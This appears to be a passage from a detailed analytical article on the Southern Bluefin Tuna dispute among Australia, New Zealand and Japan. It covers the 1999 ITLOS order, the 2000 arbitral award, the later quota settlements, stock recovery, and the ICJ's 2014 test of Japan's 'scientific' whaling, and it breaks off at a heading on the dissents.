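The judges had two better grounds for leaving out Japan's access to ports and fishing grounds. First, Japan had not asked for it in its counter-request, and article 290 allows interim measures only when a party requests them. Second, a provision of UNCLOS that Kwiatkowska cites exempts a coastal state from compulsory arbitration over its rights to the fish in its own waters. According to Hayashi, Australia's view was that Japan had no right to fish there without Australian permission. That provision covers fish but not harbours, so it would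 not have stopped the judges from dealing with the ports.

### Freezing the catch of a depleted stock

The judges accepted that the stock was severely depleted but let the three countries keep catching the amounts they had last agreed on, whose total had not changed from 1989 to 1997. Wolfrum and colleagues favoured lower catches by everyone. They linked such a cut to the duty to cooperate in article 64 of UNCLOS, which suggests that they expected governments to negotiate it.

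Shearer thought the judges could not impose a cut nobody had requested. The Tribunal's rules let it prescribe measures "different in whole or in part" from those requested, but he read this only as a power to grant part of a request or to modify it. If the rule let judges impose measures wholly at odds with what anyone had asked for, he wrote, it would be invalid because UNCLOS does not allow that. A cut would also have come as "an unwelcome surprise to all parties".

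The order did, however, substantially cut the catch Japan had planned. Japan's allocation plus a third season of experiments would have come to about 8,000 tonnes in 2000, and (c) and (d) reduced this to 4,578. Even after the deduction for the 1999 fish was complete, Japan would have been limited to 6,065 tonnes, a quarter less than it had planned.

The freeze did not cover everyone who fished the stock. The three countries' limits added up to about 70 per cent of the 16,500 tonnes that Japan estimated the world caught each year, and the catches of countries outside the 1993 Convention were rising. The judges told the Tribunal's registrar to notify every UNCLOS member in the fishery of the measures, but they could not bind states that were not parties to the case. They could only urge the three, in measure (f), to negotiate with the others. Warioba voted against that as well, because the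 other countries had no part in the dispute. Shearer thought it permissible because it was closely related to what the applicants had asked for, and without an agreement with the other countries, the total catch could keep growing even if all three states obeyed the order.

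## Why was the order revoked a year later, and how was the dispute settled?

ITLOS could make its order only because the arbitrators appeared, on a first look, to have jurisdiction over the case, which Japan had denied from the start. In August 2000 four of the five arbitrators agreed with Japan that they lacked jurisdiction, on a point that ITLOS had covered in a single clause, and the arbitrators revoked the order.

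### The first look in Hamburg

Japan had argued that the dispute concerned the 1993 Convention and not UNCLOS. In paragraphs 45 to 62 of its order, ITLOS found that it could concern both. UNCLOS requires states to cooperate in conserving southern bluefin tuna, so the three countries' conduct in the Commission was also evidence of whether they were meeting their UNCLOS duties. On this view, the same fishing by Japan could breach both treaties.

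Japan also argued that Australia and New Zealand had started proceedings before exhausting other ways to settle the dispute. The judges noted that the two countries had cited UNCLOS in their diplomatic notes, had regarded the talks as taking place under both treaties, and had declared the talks over. They wrote that a state does not have to continue "when it concludes that the possibilities of settlement have been exhausted". This test is easy to meet because the state that wants to sue decides whether those possibilities have been exhausted.

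Japan's remaining objection was that the 1993 Convention had its own procedure for disputes, which ruled out UNCLOS arbitration. Australia and New Zealand relied on article 282 of UNCLOS, under which another treaty's procedure takes over only if it is compulsory and leads to a binding decision. The 1993 Convention has no such procedure. The judges wrote, without giving reasons, that the 1993 Convention "does not preclude recourse" to arbitration under UNCLOS. They did not discuss whether the three countries had meant to keep tuna disputes out of any court that one of them had not accepted. To issue an interim order, they needed only to find that the UNCLOS articles "appear to afford a basis" for jurisdiction.

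### The offer of 1,500 tonnes

The arbitrators heard the parties in Washington in May 2000. Their president was Stephen Schwebel, who had recently retired as president of the International Court of Justice. According to Serdy, Japan made a new argument there, that nothing was left to decide about the tonnage because it had now accepted a limit of 1,500 tonnes for its experimental fishing.

Japan's offer of 1,500 tonnes was the most that Australia and New Zealand would consider in the spring of 1999, when Japan was insisting on about 1,800, but the two countries no longer accepted that figure. The arbitrators added that even an accepted offer would not have ended the dispute, which "concerns the quality as well as the quantity" of the programme. Japan also still claimed that it could fish beyond the last agreed limits whenever the Commission failed to set new ones.

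Australia and New Zealand also had a practical reason to refuse the 1,500 tonnes. Under the ITLOS order, Japan could not take any experimental fish above its allocation without their consent, so agreeing would have increased the catch.

### How article 281 ended the case

Japan lost most of its arguments in Washington. One was that it had fully discharged its UNCLOS duties on tuna by joining the 1993 Convention. The arbitrators doubted this, because each of the three countries would then owe those duties to every other UNCLOS member but not to the other two. They found instead "a single dispute arising under both Conventions". On the main questions of jurisdiction, the two panels compare as follows:

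| Question | ITLOS, August 1999 | Arbitrators, August 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the dispute fall under UNCLOS? | Apparently yes | Yes, and under the 1993 Convention too |
| Had the parties negotiated enough? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the 1993 Convention rule out UNCLOS arbitration? | Apparently no | Yes |

The arbitrators based their answer to the last question on article 281 of UNCLOS. It covers states that have agreed to settle a dispute by peaceful means of their own choice. They can use the UNCLOS procedures only if those means have failed and if their agreement "does not exclude any further procedure". The majority reasoned in these steps:

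1. Article 16 of the 1993 Convention is an agreement of this kind, since it tells members to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means.
2. Those means had failed. The talks had been "prolonged, intense and serious", and nobody has to negotiate for ever.
3. Article 16 allows a case to go to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice only if every party to the dispute consents.
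4. If one of them refuses, the parties must keep looking for a settlement by the peaceful means that article 16 lists.
5. Article 16 therefore excludes any procedure that one party can force on another, including arbitration under UNCLOS, although it does not mention UNCLOS.

The majority found support in an annex to the 1993 Convention, which sets out that treaty's own arbitration process. They also noted that UNCLOS exempts, or lets states exempt, large classes of disputes from binding decisions. Given this, they saw less reason not to read another treaty as creating an exemption.

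This reading preserves Japan's right to refuse, which would have been worth little if Australia and New Zealand could have brought the same dispute to arbitration by citing UNCLOS instead. But the three countries signed the 1993 Convention in May 1993, and UNCLOS did not bind any of them until November 1994. It is therefore uncertain whether they meant article 16 to exclude a procedure that none of them could yet use against another.

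Sir Kenneth Keith, a New Zealand judge whom Australia and New Zealand had nominated, disagreed with the majority on this point in a separate opinion. He did not think article 16 was the kind of agreement that article 281 describes, because it does not commit the parties to any particular method of settlement. He also thought it applied only to disputes about the 1993 Convention, not to a claim that Japan had broken UNCLOS. He accepted that states could give up UNCLOS arbitration in a later treaty, but only in "strong and particular wording", because compulsory settlement is central to UNCLOS.

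Keith's argument about the wording is stronger. Under the majority's reading, a state can lose its right to a binding decision through a clause whose drafters may not have been thinking about that right. In a 2003 article that Serdy considers the most forceful of many criticisms, David Colson and Peggy Hoyle pointed out the perverse result that, if compulsory settlement were all that mattered, Australia and New Zealand "would have been better off not having" the Commission. Crawford had made much the same point to the arbitrators. In a published reply to Colson and Hoyle, Kwiatkowska argued that the majority was right.

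Later tribunals have tended to agree with Keith. In the 2001 MOX Plant case, which Ireland brought over a British nuclear fuel plant, ITLOS found that dispute procedures in other treaties did not displace UNCLOS arbitration, because they did not cover disputes about UNCLOS itself. In 2015 the arbitrators in the Philippines' case against China over the South China Sea agreed with Keith that an exclusion must be express, but their decision did not depend on this, because they had already found that the declaration China relied on was not a treaty.

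Serdy thinks Australia and New Zealand may have missed another way to establish jurisdiction. The arbitrators wrote that a state's conduct might be so "egregious", with such grave consequences, that a tribunal would still have jurisdiction under UNCLOS, and they mentioned article 300, the duty to act in good faith. Australia and New Zealand had cited this article in Hamburg, but in Washington they said they were not accusing Japan of a separate breach of it. Such an accusation probably would not have saved their case, because the arbitrators were describing an extreme situation, and Japan had negotiated for months, consulted outside scientists and caught about 2,000 extra tonnes a year.

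### What the arbitrators wrote as they lifted the measures

The arbitrators revoked the ITLOS measures with immediate effect in their award of 4 August 2000. They wrote that the measures had helped bring the parties' positions closer together, and that revocation did not allow anyone to disregard the order's effects or the decisions governments had taken to comply with it. They added that the 1993 Convention still required the three countries to try to settle the dispute, and told them to avoid unilateral acts that might aggravate it.

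These remarks were not binding, because the arbitrators had just found that they had no power over the case. Australia, on the losing side, still used them. In a statement published by Scoop, its attorney-general, Daryl Williams, quoted the advice about the order's effects and stressed that nobody had ruled on whether Japan's fishing was lawful. Warren Truss, the fisheries minister, called on Japan not to act unilaterally. Both ministers said they were disappointed.

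### Outside scientists with the power to decide

Japan was now legally free to resume its programme, which it had planned to run until August 2001. Instead it told Australia and New Zealand that it did not intend to fish experimentally on its own again, and proposed high-level talks to restore cooperation in the Commission.

In November 2000 the members agreed to have independent scientists design a research programme, including a scientific fishing component. Serdy reports that the scientists' recommendations would become the Commission's decision unless all the members agreed to change them. This reversed the effect of the unanimity rule, which under the December 1998 terms would have let any member block the scientists' advice by voting against it.

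Each side gave up something it had fought for. In Hamburg, Japan had asked for independent scientists to settle whatever the three countries could not agree on. It now got this for the design of research, but it could no longer design or start a programme alone. Australia and New Zealand gave up their veto over the design. The governments still decided the size of the catch, which involved most of the money.

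The Commission adopted the scientists' programme in April 2001. It was much broader than Japan's experiment, and centred on establishing the true catch, building a better model of the stock, and tagging fish. It also put observers on fishing boats. The 1998 reviewers had doubted whether crews would report the tags they found, and observers could help resolve this because scientists can compare tag reports from boats with and without them.

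Serdy thinks the programme eventually gave the Commission a much better basis for its decisions, but that it would be an exaggeration to say it ended disagreement about the stock.

### The bargain over 711 tonnes

To comply with the order, Japan had given up 711 tonnes of its ordinary catch in the 1999 season. After the arbitrators revoked the order, the governments disagreed about whether Japan could reclaim this tonnage. The answer was not obvious from the award, because the arbitrators had removed the legal reason for the reduction but had also told the parties not to disregard the order's effects.

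Australia and New Zealand settled by letting Japan add 356 tonnes to its catch in 2001, which brought its limit for the year to 6,421 tonnes, according to Just Food, a food industry news site. Japan permanently gave up the other half, 355 tonnes, which was about a tenth of the 3,662 tonnes its boats had caught in two years of experimental fishing. Australia and New Zealand had originally wanted Japan to give up an amount equal to the whole experimental catch.

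### The old quotas return

The 2001 settlement did not include a total allowable catch, but the scientists were no longer the main obstacle to setting one. In August 2001 the Scientific Committee unanimously concluded that an immediate cut in catches was not needed to prevent a collapse, though it warned that the stock might decline further if catches stayed the same. It left governments to decide how far to go to guard against that risk.

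At the Commission's meeting that October, Japan asked for 500 more tonnes, to be shared among the members in proportion to their quotas. The others refused, and Just Food reported that the talks had broken down and that Japan looked likely to raise its catch unilaterally. The members agreed in principle to hold catches at current levels, but they did not know what those levels were because the figures for Indonesia were so uncertain. They failed to agree again in 2002, when Japan argued that a limit set at the level of the 2001 catch would leave a surplus to share among existing members.

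In April 2003 a workshop concluded that better monitoring at Indonesian docks had resolved many of the doubts about Indonesia's catch. Later that year the Commission adopted its first total allowable catch since 1997. In tonnes:

| | 1989 to 1997 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 5,265 | 5,265 |
| Japan | 6,065 | 6,065 |
| New Zealand | 420 | 420 |
| South Korea | – | 1,140 |
| Taiwan | – | 1,140 |
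| Total | 11,750 | 14,030 |

The Commission set aside another 900 tonnes for cooperating countries that were not members, most of it for Indonesia. The three original members returned to exactly the shares ITLOS had frozen in 1999. The new total mostly confirmed what countries were already doing. An earlier CCSBT paper shows that the voluntary and agreed limits of these five added up to 14,030 tonnes.

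Australia and New Zealand had argued for the old allocations throughout, and Japan had by now admitted that the stock could not return to its 1980 level by 2020. But Serdy attributes the two countries' success to an "entirely unrelated reason", a glut of southern bluefin tuna on the Japanese market.

Japan's own reports support him on the glut. Its review of the 2003 season, which the CCSBT published, attributes low tuna prices to weak demand during the long recession and to continued high imports. Import figures published with the review show that Australia supplied about three-quarters of Japan's southern bluefin imports and was exporting more every year. Part of the pressure on Japanese boats therefore came from Australia, which had taken Japan to court. A larger quota was worth less to Japan in such a market. Japanese boats caught 5,570 tonnes in 2003, about 270 short of the season's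 limit of 5,839 tonnes, according to Japan's final CCSBT report on the season.

The glut helps explain why Japan stopped pressing for more fish, but not why the Commission could agree in 2003 after failing in 2002, when prices were presumably already poor. Uncertainty about Indonesia had been an obstacle at the two previous meetings, and the workshop had just reduced that uncertainty. The Scientific Committee had also made it easier to hold catches steady, because it had not said an immediate cut was necessary. The members needed a way to divide the total, and the old shares were the last ones they had all accepted. The judges had chosen those shares for the same reason.

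### Did the order work?

The best evidence that the order helped is the arbitrators' remark that its measures had brought the parties closer together. The arbitrators had watched the case for months and had no reason to flatter another tribunal. But they relied partly on what the parties told them about their progress, and both sides had reasons to sound hopeful. Australia and New Zealand wanted to show the measures were useful, while Japan was arguing that the three countries should settle the matter among themselves.

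Japan had planned to catch about 2,000 tonnes in a third season of experiments in mid-2000, but the order was in force until 4 August, and Japan ran no programme that summer. Including the 355 tonnes that Japan never reclaimed, the order directly kept about 2,350 tonnes of tuna in the sea, if Japan would otherwise have carried out its plan and other fleets did not catch the same fish. That is about a seventh of the world's annual catch of the species.

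It is harder to show that the order changed Japan's policy. Japan gave up unilateral experiments after the arbitrators had ruled in its favour, when no court was restraining it. If only the order had been stopping the programme, Japan would probably have resumed it in 2001. Two years of litigation may have made the programme too damaging diplomatically, whatever the result. Japan may also have wanted to end its quarrel with Australia over access to ports. And it gave up fairly little by promising not to experiment unilaterally, since it had already run two seasons of the experiment and the order had blocked a third, which left only one in the original plan.

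The timing suggests, though, that the order helped the parties settle. Japan accepted 1,500 tonnes, a figure it had rejected in 1999, while the order barred it from taking any extra fish without consent. After the Canberra talks that the judges had urged, the Commission made further progress in November 1999 and March 2000, before the arbitrators had heard the case. Negotiating would probably have been harder during a third season of experimental fishing, since the second had prompted Australia and New Zealand to go to court.

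The award may also have helped the settlement. Once the arbitrators ruled that they had no jurisdiction under UNCLOS, Australia and New Zealand had no court that could hear their case without Japan's consent, so they had more reason to compromise on research and to let Japan reclaim half of its 711 tonnes. If the arbitrators had upheld the order and heard the case, Japan would have stayed banned from extra fishing for perhaps another year or two, but Australia and New Zealand would have had less reason to let outsiders design the research.

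The order therefore probably deserves some of the credit for the research agreement of 2001, because it stopped the fishing that was driving the parties apart while they negotiated. It deserves much less credit for the quotas of 2003, which came three years after it was revoked. The Commission had also twice failed to agree on a limit since the 2001 agreement. Prices and better figures for Indonesia's catch explain more about why the quotas were agreed.

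## What has happened to the tuna since, and was the caution justified?

The stock reached its lowest point in 2009, ten years after the hearing in Hamburg, and has grown ever since. CCSBT's *Report on Biology, Stock Status and Management of Southern Bluefin Tuna* (2023) estimates that the stock's breeding capacity in 2009 was 10 per cent of its level before fishing began. In its 2026 assessment, CCSBT put the stock at 28 per cent of that original level.

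| Year | Share of unfished breeding capacity | Range | Total allowable catch that year (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 10% | – | 11,810 |
| 2020 | 20% | 16–24% | 17,647 |
| 2023 | 23% | 21–29% | 17,647 |
| 2026 | 28% | 21–37% | 20,647 |

Since 2017 the Commission's scientists have measured "total reproductive output" instead of parental biomass, a similar measure that gives more weight to older fish, which produce more young. The 10 per cent figure for 2009 was reconstructed later. At the time, the Scientific Committee thought the parental biomass was about 5 per cent of its unfished level or less.

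### The fish that nobody reported

In October 2005 the Committee told governments that the breeding stock was declining and must not fall further. The members considered cutting the catch by about 30 per cent but could not agree (Japan for Sustainability, *No Agreement Reached on Southern Bluefin Tuna Catch Reduction*, 2006). They agreed only to catch no more in 2006 than in 2005.

Australia also brought an analysis of Japanese fish auctions to the Commission that year. It suggested that far more southern bluefin was passing through wholesale markets than the official catches could account for. Australia and Japan agreed to independent reviews of the markets and of the Australian farms that fatten young tuna caught in nets.

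Polacheck and Davies (2008), in *Considerations of the Implications of Large Unreported Catches of Southern Bluefin Tuna*, report that the market review's panel could not agree on the details, because some fish go through two auctions, supermarkets buy others directly, and frozen tuna can sit in storage for years. The panel therefore gave two sets of estimates, but the gap was very large in both, at about 178,000 tonnes between 1985 and 2005, including 133,000 from 1994 onward. That averages about 11,000 tonnes a year after the 1993 Convention came into force, nearly as much as the three countries' combined official limit of 11,750.

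Nobody has established exactly which boats caught these fish. The Commission's scientists assumed that Japanese longliners took a significant share. Japan acknowledged a substantial unreported catch for 2005, and there were no reports of much fishing on the main grounds by countries outside the Commission. Polacheck was not a neutral observer, having worked on Australia's side in the tuna case, but the estimates came from the independent panel. The Commission still warns in its reports that catches over those 10 to 20 years may have been much higher than reported. It also mentions possible bias in the figures for the surface fishery, which is mainly Australian.

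Japan accepted a cut at the Commission's meeting in October 2006. Its allocation fell from 6,065 tonnes to 3,000 for five years from 2007, according to The Japan Times' *Tuna shortage to hit next year* (2006). The Commission then cut Japan's limit further, to 2,261 tonnes for 2010 and 2011, according to the New Zealand fisheries report *Southern Bluefin Tuna (STN)*.

There were signs of trouble before the case. In December 1996 a surveillance flight found at least 50 longliners, 40 of them Japanese, on a prime ground that Japan had closed to fishing. In the late 1990s a scientist gave the Committee an analysis of the market figures, but withdrew it over doubts about their reliability. Polacheck and Davies add that the members failed to agree on the state of the stock partly because they could not agree on how much unreported catch to assume.

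The findings also cast doubt on how well the 1999 order worked. Japan had documented its compliance almost to the tonne, but the judges had left each government to report on its own fleet. If Japanese boats took even half of an average year's hidden catch in 1999, Japan's real total would have been about 13,000 tonnes, not the 7,552 it declared.

### What a hidden catch does to the catch rate

The forecasts of the 1990s relied on longliners' catches per 1,000 hooks. Unreported fish can distort these rates, and the effect depends on which hooks caught them. If a fleet sets a million hooks and catches 4,000 fish but records only 2,000, its logbooks show a rate of 2 per 1,000 hooks instead of the true 4, and the stock looks smaller than it is.

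Now suppose the fleet accurately records 2,000 fish from its million hooks, then sets another million in a closed area without reporting them. The recorded rate of 2 fish per 1,000 hooks is correct, but scientists count only half of the fish that died. Virtual population analysis works backwards from the catch, so their estimates of past numbers are too low. They also misjudge how much fishing the stock can withstand. If the stock just holds steady while boats report 17,000 tonnes a year but actually take 28,000, it is more productive than it seems.

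Polacheck and Davies found more support for the second kind of hiding. Observers aboard Japanese boats had recorded catch rates slightly below those the crews reported, and boats without observers reported much the same rates as boats with them. Licensed boats also had plenty of time to fish illegally, since the official seasons covered at most 36 per cent of the days they could have been at sea. Even so, the Committee's scientists thought it most realistic that between a quarter and three-quarters of the hidden fish came from hooks in the logbooks, which would mean that the main index of the stock had been wrong for over a decade.

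Japan's experimental programme could not have found this problem, because it relied on the official catch figures being correct. The 2001 research programme was at least right to give priority to establishing the true catch.

### A rule agreed in advance

By 2006 the Commission had adopted a formula for setting quotas but had not put it into effect. The formula's main input was the longline catch rate, which the market review had just cast doubt on. In 2011 the members adopted a new formula, called a management procedure. Every three years, scientists put the latest data into it to calculate the total allowable catch. The original inputs were the longline catch rate and an aerial survey of juveniles. The aim was a 70 per cent chance of rebuilding the breeding stock to 20 per cent of its unfished level by 2035.

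*A scientific alternative to moratoria for rebuilding depleted international tuna stocks* (Hillary, Preece and colleagues, 2015) explains how the members chose the formula. Scientists tested the candidate formulas on a wide range of simulated stocks, from pessimistic to optimistic. They looked for one that worked acceptably even when its users were wrong about the state of the stock. No other internationally managed tuna stock had a procedure tested so thoroughly.

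This meant the members no longer had to decide which model was right, which the Committee had been unable to do in 1996. They only had to decide that the rule was good enough across all the plausible models. Richard Hillary, of Australia's national science agency CSIRO, told ASBTIA, the Australian tuna industry's association, that members used to argue over quotas every year and that the formula uses inputs they all accept.

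The rule is also close to what Australia and New Zealand had wanted from Japan in 1999, a schedule of quota changes, cuts as well as increases, that everyone agreed to before the results came in. But it applies to the whole fishery, and the members adopted it only after another decade of decline and a scandal over catches. It would probably have been much harder to agree on in 1999, when Japan expected good results and the others expected bad ones.

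The aerial survey ended after 2017, and in 2019 the members replaced the formula with the "Cape Town Procedure". This aims for an even chance of reaching 30 per cent of unfished breeding capacity by 2035. It still uses the longline catch rate, but adds two kinds of genetic data that do not depend on captains' logbooks:

- **Gene tagging:** scientists take a tissue sample from two-year-old fish, release them, and later look for the same DNA in the catch. The rarer the matches, the more young fish there are.
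- **Close-kin analysis:** scientists compare the DNA of adults and juveniles to find parents and their offspring. Again, the more adults there are, the rarer the matches.

The first of these also removes the old worry that crews would not report the tags they found, as long as scientists take the DNA samples from the catch themselves.

Squares where no one fished are still hard to account for. *The southern bluefin tuna stock assessment in 2023* (Hillary, Preece and colleagues, 2023) reports that a working group considered a test that would count some squares without data as empty, but dropped it because it would have biased the latest year's figure. Still, the stock estimate no longer depends on such choices as heavily as Japan's forecast did in 1996. In 2023 a team that included both Australian and Japanese scientists ran 12 alternative versions of the assessment, and the estimate stayed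 between 20 and 26 per cent of the stock's unfished level. One version left out the genetic evidence on parents and offspring, and another used the market panel's other estimate of hidden catches.

The total allowable catch is 20,647 tonnes a year for 2024 to 2026. At its 2026 meeting the Commission raised it to 23,647 tonnes for 2027 to 2029, according to CCSBT. The 3,000-tonne increase is the largest the procedure allows at one time. Each year the Scientific Committee also checks for "exceptional circumstances", conditions unusual enough to cast doubt on the formula's result. In 2026 it found one, an unusually high catch rate for 2025, but left its advice unchanged because the trend was upward and it judged the risk low. That may well be right, but a surprisingly good catch rate also misled forecasters in the early 1990s.

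The formula does not divide the total among countries. Glen Holmes of the Pew Charitable Trusts told Mongabay that the formula was the "gold standard" for tuna, but Mongabay also reported that the members were quarrelling over their shares in 2025. In 2026 they settled the shares for 2027 to 2029. Japan's annual limit for 2024 to 2026 is 7,247 tonnes. That is more than its 1999 allocation of 6,065 tonnes, but less than the 8,263 tonnes it would have caught that year if it had taken its full allocation as well as the experimental fish.

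### Whose forecast came nearer?

The breeding stock very probably missed the Commission's goal of returning to its 1980 level by 2020, and Japan had accepted by 2003 that it would. This can only be checked indirectly, because scientists now compare the stock with its unfished size. In 2020 the breeding stock was only about twice as large as at its lowest point. It had fallen for a long time before reaching that point, since boats were still catching about 45,000 tonnes a year in the early 1980s.

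The pessimists were right about the direction of the stock. Greig had told the judges that the number of breeders began to rise in 1994, but it did not reach its low until 2009.

One missed goal cannot prove that a forecast probability was wrong, however. In the 1996 forecasts, Japan put the chance of missing the goal at 21 per cent, Australia at 64 and New Zealand at 71. The outcome was therefore about three times as likely on Australia's forecast as on Japan's, which is modest evidence for Australia's. It is much stronger evidence against the 96 per cent chance of meeting the goal that Greig gave the judges, which implied that the stock would miss it only one time in 25.

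The hidden catches complicate this comparison because a forecast assumes a certain catch. If boats were taking far more than the official totals, the comparison isn't a fair test of Japan's model. Perhaps the stock would have recovered as Japan expected if everyone had kept to the limits. It has grown quickly since the cuts, and the Commission now expects to reach its 2035 target by 2028, which gives this some support.

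Japan's forecast was still poor advice, because a government that set quotas by it would have seen the stock decline anyway. Some of the Australian assessments in the 1990s had allowed for catches above the official figures, while the Japanese ones used only the official figures. The Japanese scientists may have understood the fish reasonably well but been mistaken about how much the fleet was catching.

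Australia's forecast had the same weakness to a lesser degree, and some of its pessimism may have come from boats under-reporting their catch rates. Australia's scientists had estimated the odds better and been more willing to question the catch figures, but that does not mean they had understood the stock correctly.

### Would 2,000 tonnes a year have mattered?

On its own, the experimental catch probably made little difference to the stock. The reported world catch in 1999 was 19,529 tonnes, according to the New Zealand Ministry for Primary Industries' *Southern Bluefin Tuna (STN)* (2024). Japan's 2,198 experimental tonnes equalled about 11 per cent of that, or about 7 per cent of the total if the hidden catch that year was near its average. Three seasons of experiments would have taken about 5,700 tonnes, against some 133,000 hidden tonnes from 1994 to 2005. Greig was right that the programme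 alone would not ruin the stock, though he could not have known how small it was compared with the hidden catch.

This also supports Crawford's objection to Japan's payback offer, which depended on showing that the programme had harmed the stock. Scientists could not have detected the effect of catching 2,000 tonnes in a fishery where about five times as much went unrecorded.

The case for stopping the fishing also rests on the harm that repeated catches could have done. Judge Treves had argued that the danger lay in the accumulation of small harms, and the stock was in fact heading towards its lowest level. If Japan had established that a member could add 2,000 tonnes whenever the Commission was deadlocked, others could have done the same, and the Commission was deadlocked in most years between 1998 and 2003. This part of the argument is speculative, because Japan gave up the practice.

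### Judging the order by what came later

The low of 2009 does not prove the judges right. They had to decide in August 1999 with the evidence they had, and whether their caution was sensible depends on that evidence, not on whether the danger arrived. The order also lasted less than a year and kept at most roughly 2,350 tonnes of tuna in the sea, so it was not the main cause of whatever happened to the stock over the next decade.

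Every assessment since has supported the judges' most important premise, that the stock was severely depleted. Their remarks about "further deterioration" also look better supported now than when Japan was disputing them. Warioba and Churchill had objected that nobody had shown the old catch limit to be safe. The stock did keep falling while governments reported catches close to that limit, but real catches were much higher, so the decline does not show that the limit was too high.

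In hindsight, halting the experiment also seems to have been a smaller loss to science. Better catch figures, genetic data and a rule that could work despite disagreement did more to end the deadlock than sampling the empty squares probably would have. The judges deserve no credit for this, since they could not have known it at the time.

Given what the tribunal knew, its caution seems justified. The stock was very low, the fish did not breed until they were at least eight years old, and the order left Japan free to do its research within its quota. The stock did not collapse, but the case for the order never depended on a forecast that it would.

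## How have judges since tested the claim that an activity is scientific research?

Neither the judges in Hamburg nor the arbitrators in Washington decided whether Japan's experimental fishing was really research. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice had to answer almost the same question about Japan's whaling. Campbell again represented Australia, with Crawford and Burmester among its lawyers, and Butterworth again advised Japan. Sir Kenneth Keith, who had thought the tuna case should go ahead, was now one of the sixteen judges.

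### A ban with an exemption for research

The whaling treaty of 1946 set up the International Whaling Commission, which can change catch limits by a three-quarters majority, but a member that objects to a change is not bound by it. In 1982 the commission voted to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. Japan objected, then withdrew its objection in 1986. Australia said Japan withdrew it under threat of American trade sanctions.

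Article VIII of the treaty lets a government permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", on whatever conditions it "thinks fit", and exempts whales killed under such a permit from the treaty's other rules. Japan began issuing these permits for an Antarctic programme called JARPA in the 1987–88 season, as soon as the ban took effect for it. Over 18 years, Japanese boats killed more than 6,700 minke whales under the programme. In November 2005 Japan began a second phase, JARPA II, which had no end date.

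| Species | Yearly target under JARPA II | Whales killed |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic minke | 850, give or take 10% | 853 in the first season, about 450 a year on average, 103 in 2012–13 |
| Fin | 50, after a two-year trial with a target of 10 | 18 in the first seven seasons |
| Humpback | 50, after the same trial period | None |

Japan gave the programme four aims: to monitor the Antarctic ecosystem, model how whale species compete for food, track changes in the make-up of stocks, and improve the method for setting minke catches. Australia sued in May 2010. Both countries had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance, and the judges unanimously rejected Japan's one objection to it, so the case was not dismissed for lack of jurisdiction, as the tuna arbitration had been.

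Both sides agreed that all whaling, apart from traditional subsistence hunting, was either for research or subject to the bans, so if JARPA II fell outside article VIII, Japan had broken the treaty.

### Two steps

Japan first argued that judges could overrule a government's view of its own research only if that view was "arbitrary or capricious", manifestly unreasonable or in bad faith. Near the end of the hearings it accepted a stricter test, that the decision must be objectively reasonable. The Court held that the question "cannot depend simply on that State's perception", and set out two steps:

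1. Does the programme involve scientific research?
2. Is the killing "for purposes of" that research? To answer this, the judges asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims.

JARPA II passed the first step easily. Australia's expert, Marc Mangel, had proposed four criteria for scientific research: clear and achievable aims that matter for conservation, suitable methods that kill whales only when no other method would work, peer review, and no harm to the stock. The judges thought these criteria reflected one expert's view of good research rather than the meaning of the treaty. They offered no definition of their own, and accepted JARPA II as scientific research because its scientists were systematically collecting and analysing data on subjects that the whaling commission's guidelines recognised.

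At the second step, the judges took Japan's aims as stated and checked whether the killing was a sensible way to achieve them. They did not have to decide whether Japan's questions were worth asking or whether its methods were the best available.

### Why 850 whales?

The number of whales a study needs depends on how small a change the scientists want to detect, and how quickly. One of JARPA II's subjects was the share of mature female minke whales that were pregnant. If that share starts at 90 per cent, Japan's own calculations give these yearly samples:

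| Yearly fall to detect | Within six years | Within twelve years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,617 whales | 213 whales |
| 1.5% | 663 whales | 87 whales |
| 2% | 348 whales | 45 whales |

Doubling the period from six years to twelve cuts the number of whales needed each year by a factor of nearly eight. The total change is twice as large over twelve years, so scientists need only about a quarter as many whales in all, and they can spread those over twice as many years.

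Nobody disputed the formula, but the parties disagreed over why Japan had chosen a six-year period and such small changes, when other choices would have meant killing far fewer whales. Australia argued that Japan had settled on about 850 whales first and then picked values to produce that number. The judges did not say that other values would have been more scientific, but they noted that the research plan gave reasons for only one of the six measurements behind the figure, and that the choices "consistently" led to about 850. Japan's own expert, Lars Walløe, called the six-year period "arbitrary" and agreed that the Japanese scientists had not always explained their sample sizes clearly.

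For fin and humpback whales, Japan used a period of twelve years instead of six. Even so, its scientists had calculated that they needed at least 131 whales of each species a year to detect a change in the age of maturity, and the target was 50. This also weakened the case for taking 850 minke whales a year. Japan had said it needed to increase the minke catch from about 400 a year under JARPA in order to model competition among all three species, but its figures suggested that it would not learn enough about two of them.

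Japan had also given little thought to killing fewer whales. The judges accepted that examining a whale's stomach and organs requires killing it. But when one of them asked what Japan had done to assess other methods before setting its targets, Japan cited only a one-page summary of a 1997 debate and an unpublished paper from 2007, two years after JARPA II began. Both concerned the earlier programme, and the 2007 paper described killing as "more desirable" because it could recover the cost of the research.

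Japan blamed the shortfall in minke whales on a ship fire and on sabotage by anti-whaling activists. The judges accepted that sabotage might explain some of it, but the boats had caught only 505 and 551 in the two seasons before the incidents Japan described. Japan said it could still get useful results by taking longer or accepting less precision, which weakened its case by implying that it had never needed 850 a year. Japan had also kept the same aims and targets throughout. After the programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales, Japan could cite only two peer-reviewed papers, which together used data from nine whales and did not relate to the programme's aims.

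By twelve votes to four, the judges found that JARPA II involved research but that the permits were not "for purposes of" research, and they ordered Japan to revoke them. Serdy finds this distinction "rather odd", but a fleet can carry genuine scientists and still kill many more whales than they need. It is less clear why the whole programme, and not just the excess catch, then fell outside the exemption. The judges seem to have reasoned that Japan had not justified any particular number of whales.

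### Selling the meat

Australia argued that the amount of meat Japan sold cast doubt on the purpose of its whaling. But article VIII tells governments to have the whales processed as far as practicable, and all the parties accepted that this allows sales. The judges therefore held that selling meat to pay for research did not by itself disqualify a programme. A government could not, however, raise money by killing more whales than the research justified.

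The judges treated mixed motives in the same way. Governments often have several reasons for a policy, and an official who hopes to revive commercial whaling can still run a proper study, but they said the "research objectives alone must be sufficient to justify the programme". In 2012 the head of Japan's Fisheries Agency had told a parliamentary committee that the Antarctic programme, JARPA II, was necessary "to achieve a stable supply of minke whale meat". The judges used his statement only to reject Japan's argument that its choice of species distinguished its research from commercial hunting. They did not rule on whether JARPA II was commercial, because whaling outside the research exemption was illegal either way.

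### The dissents

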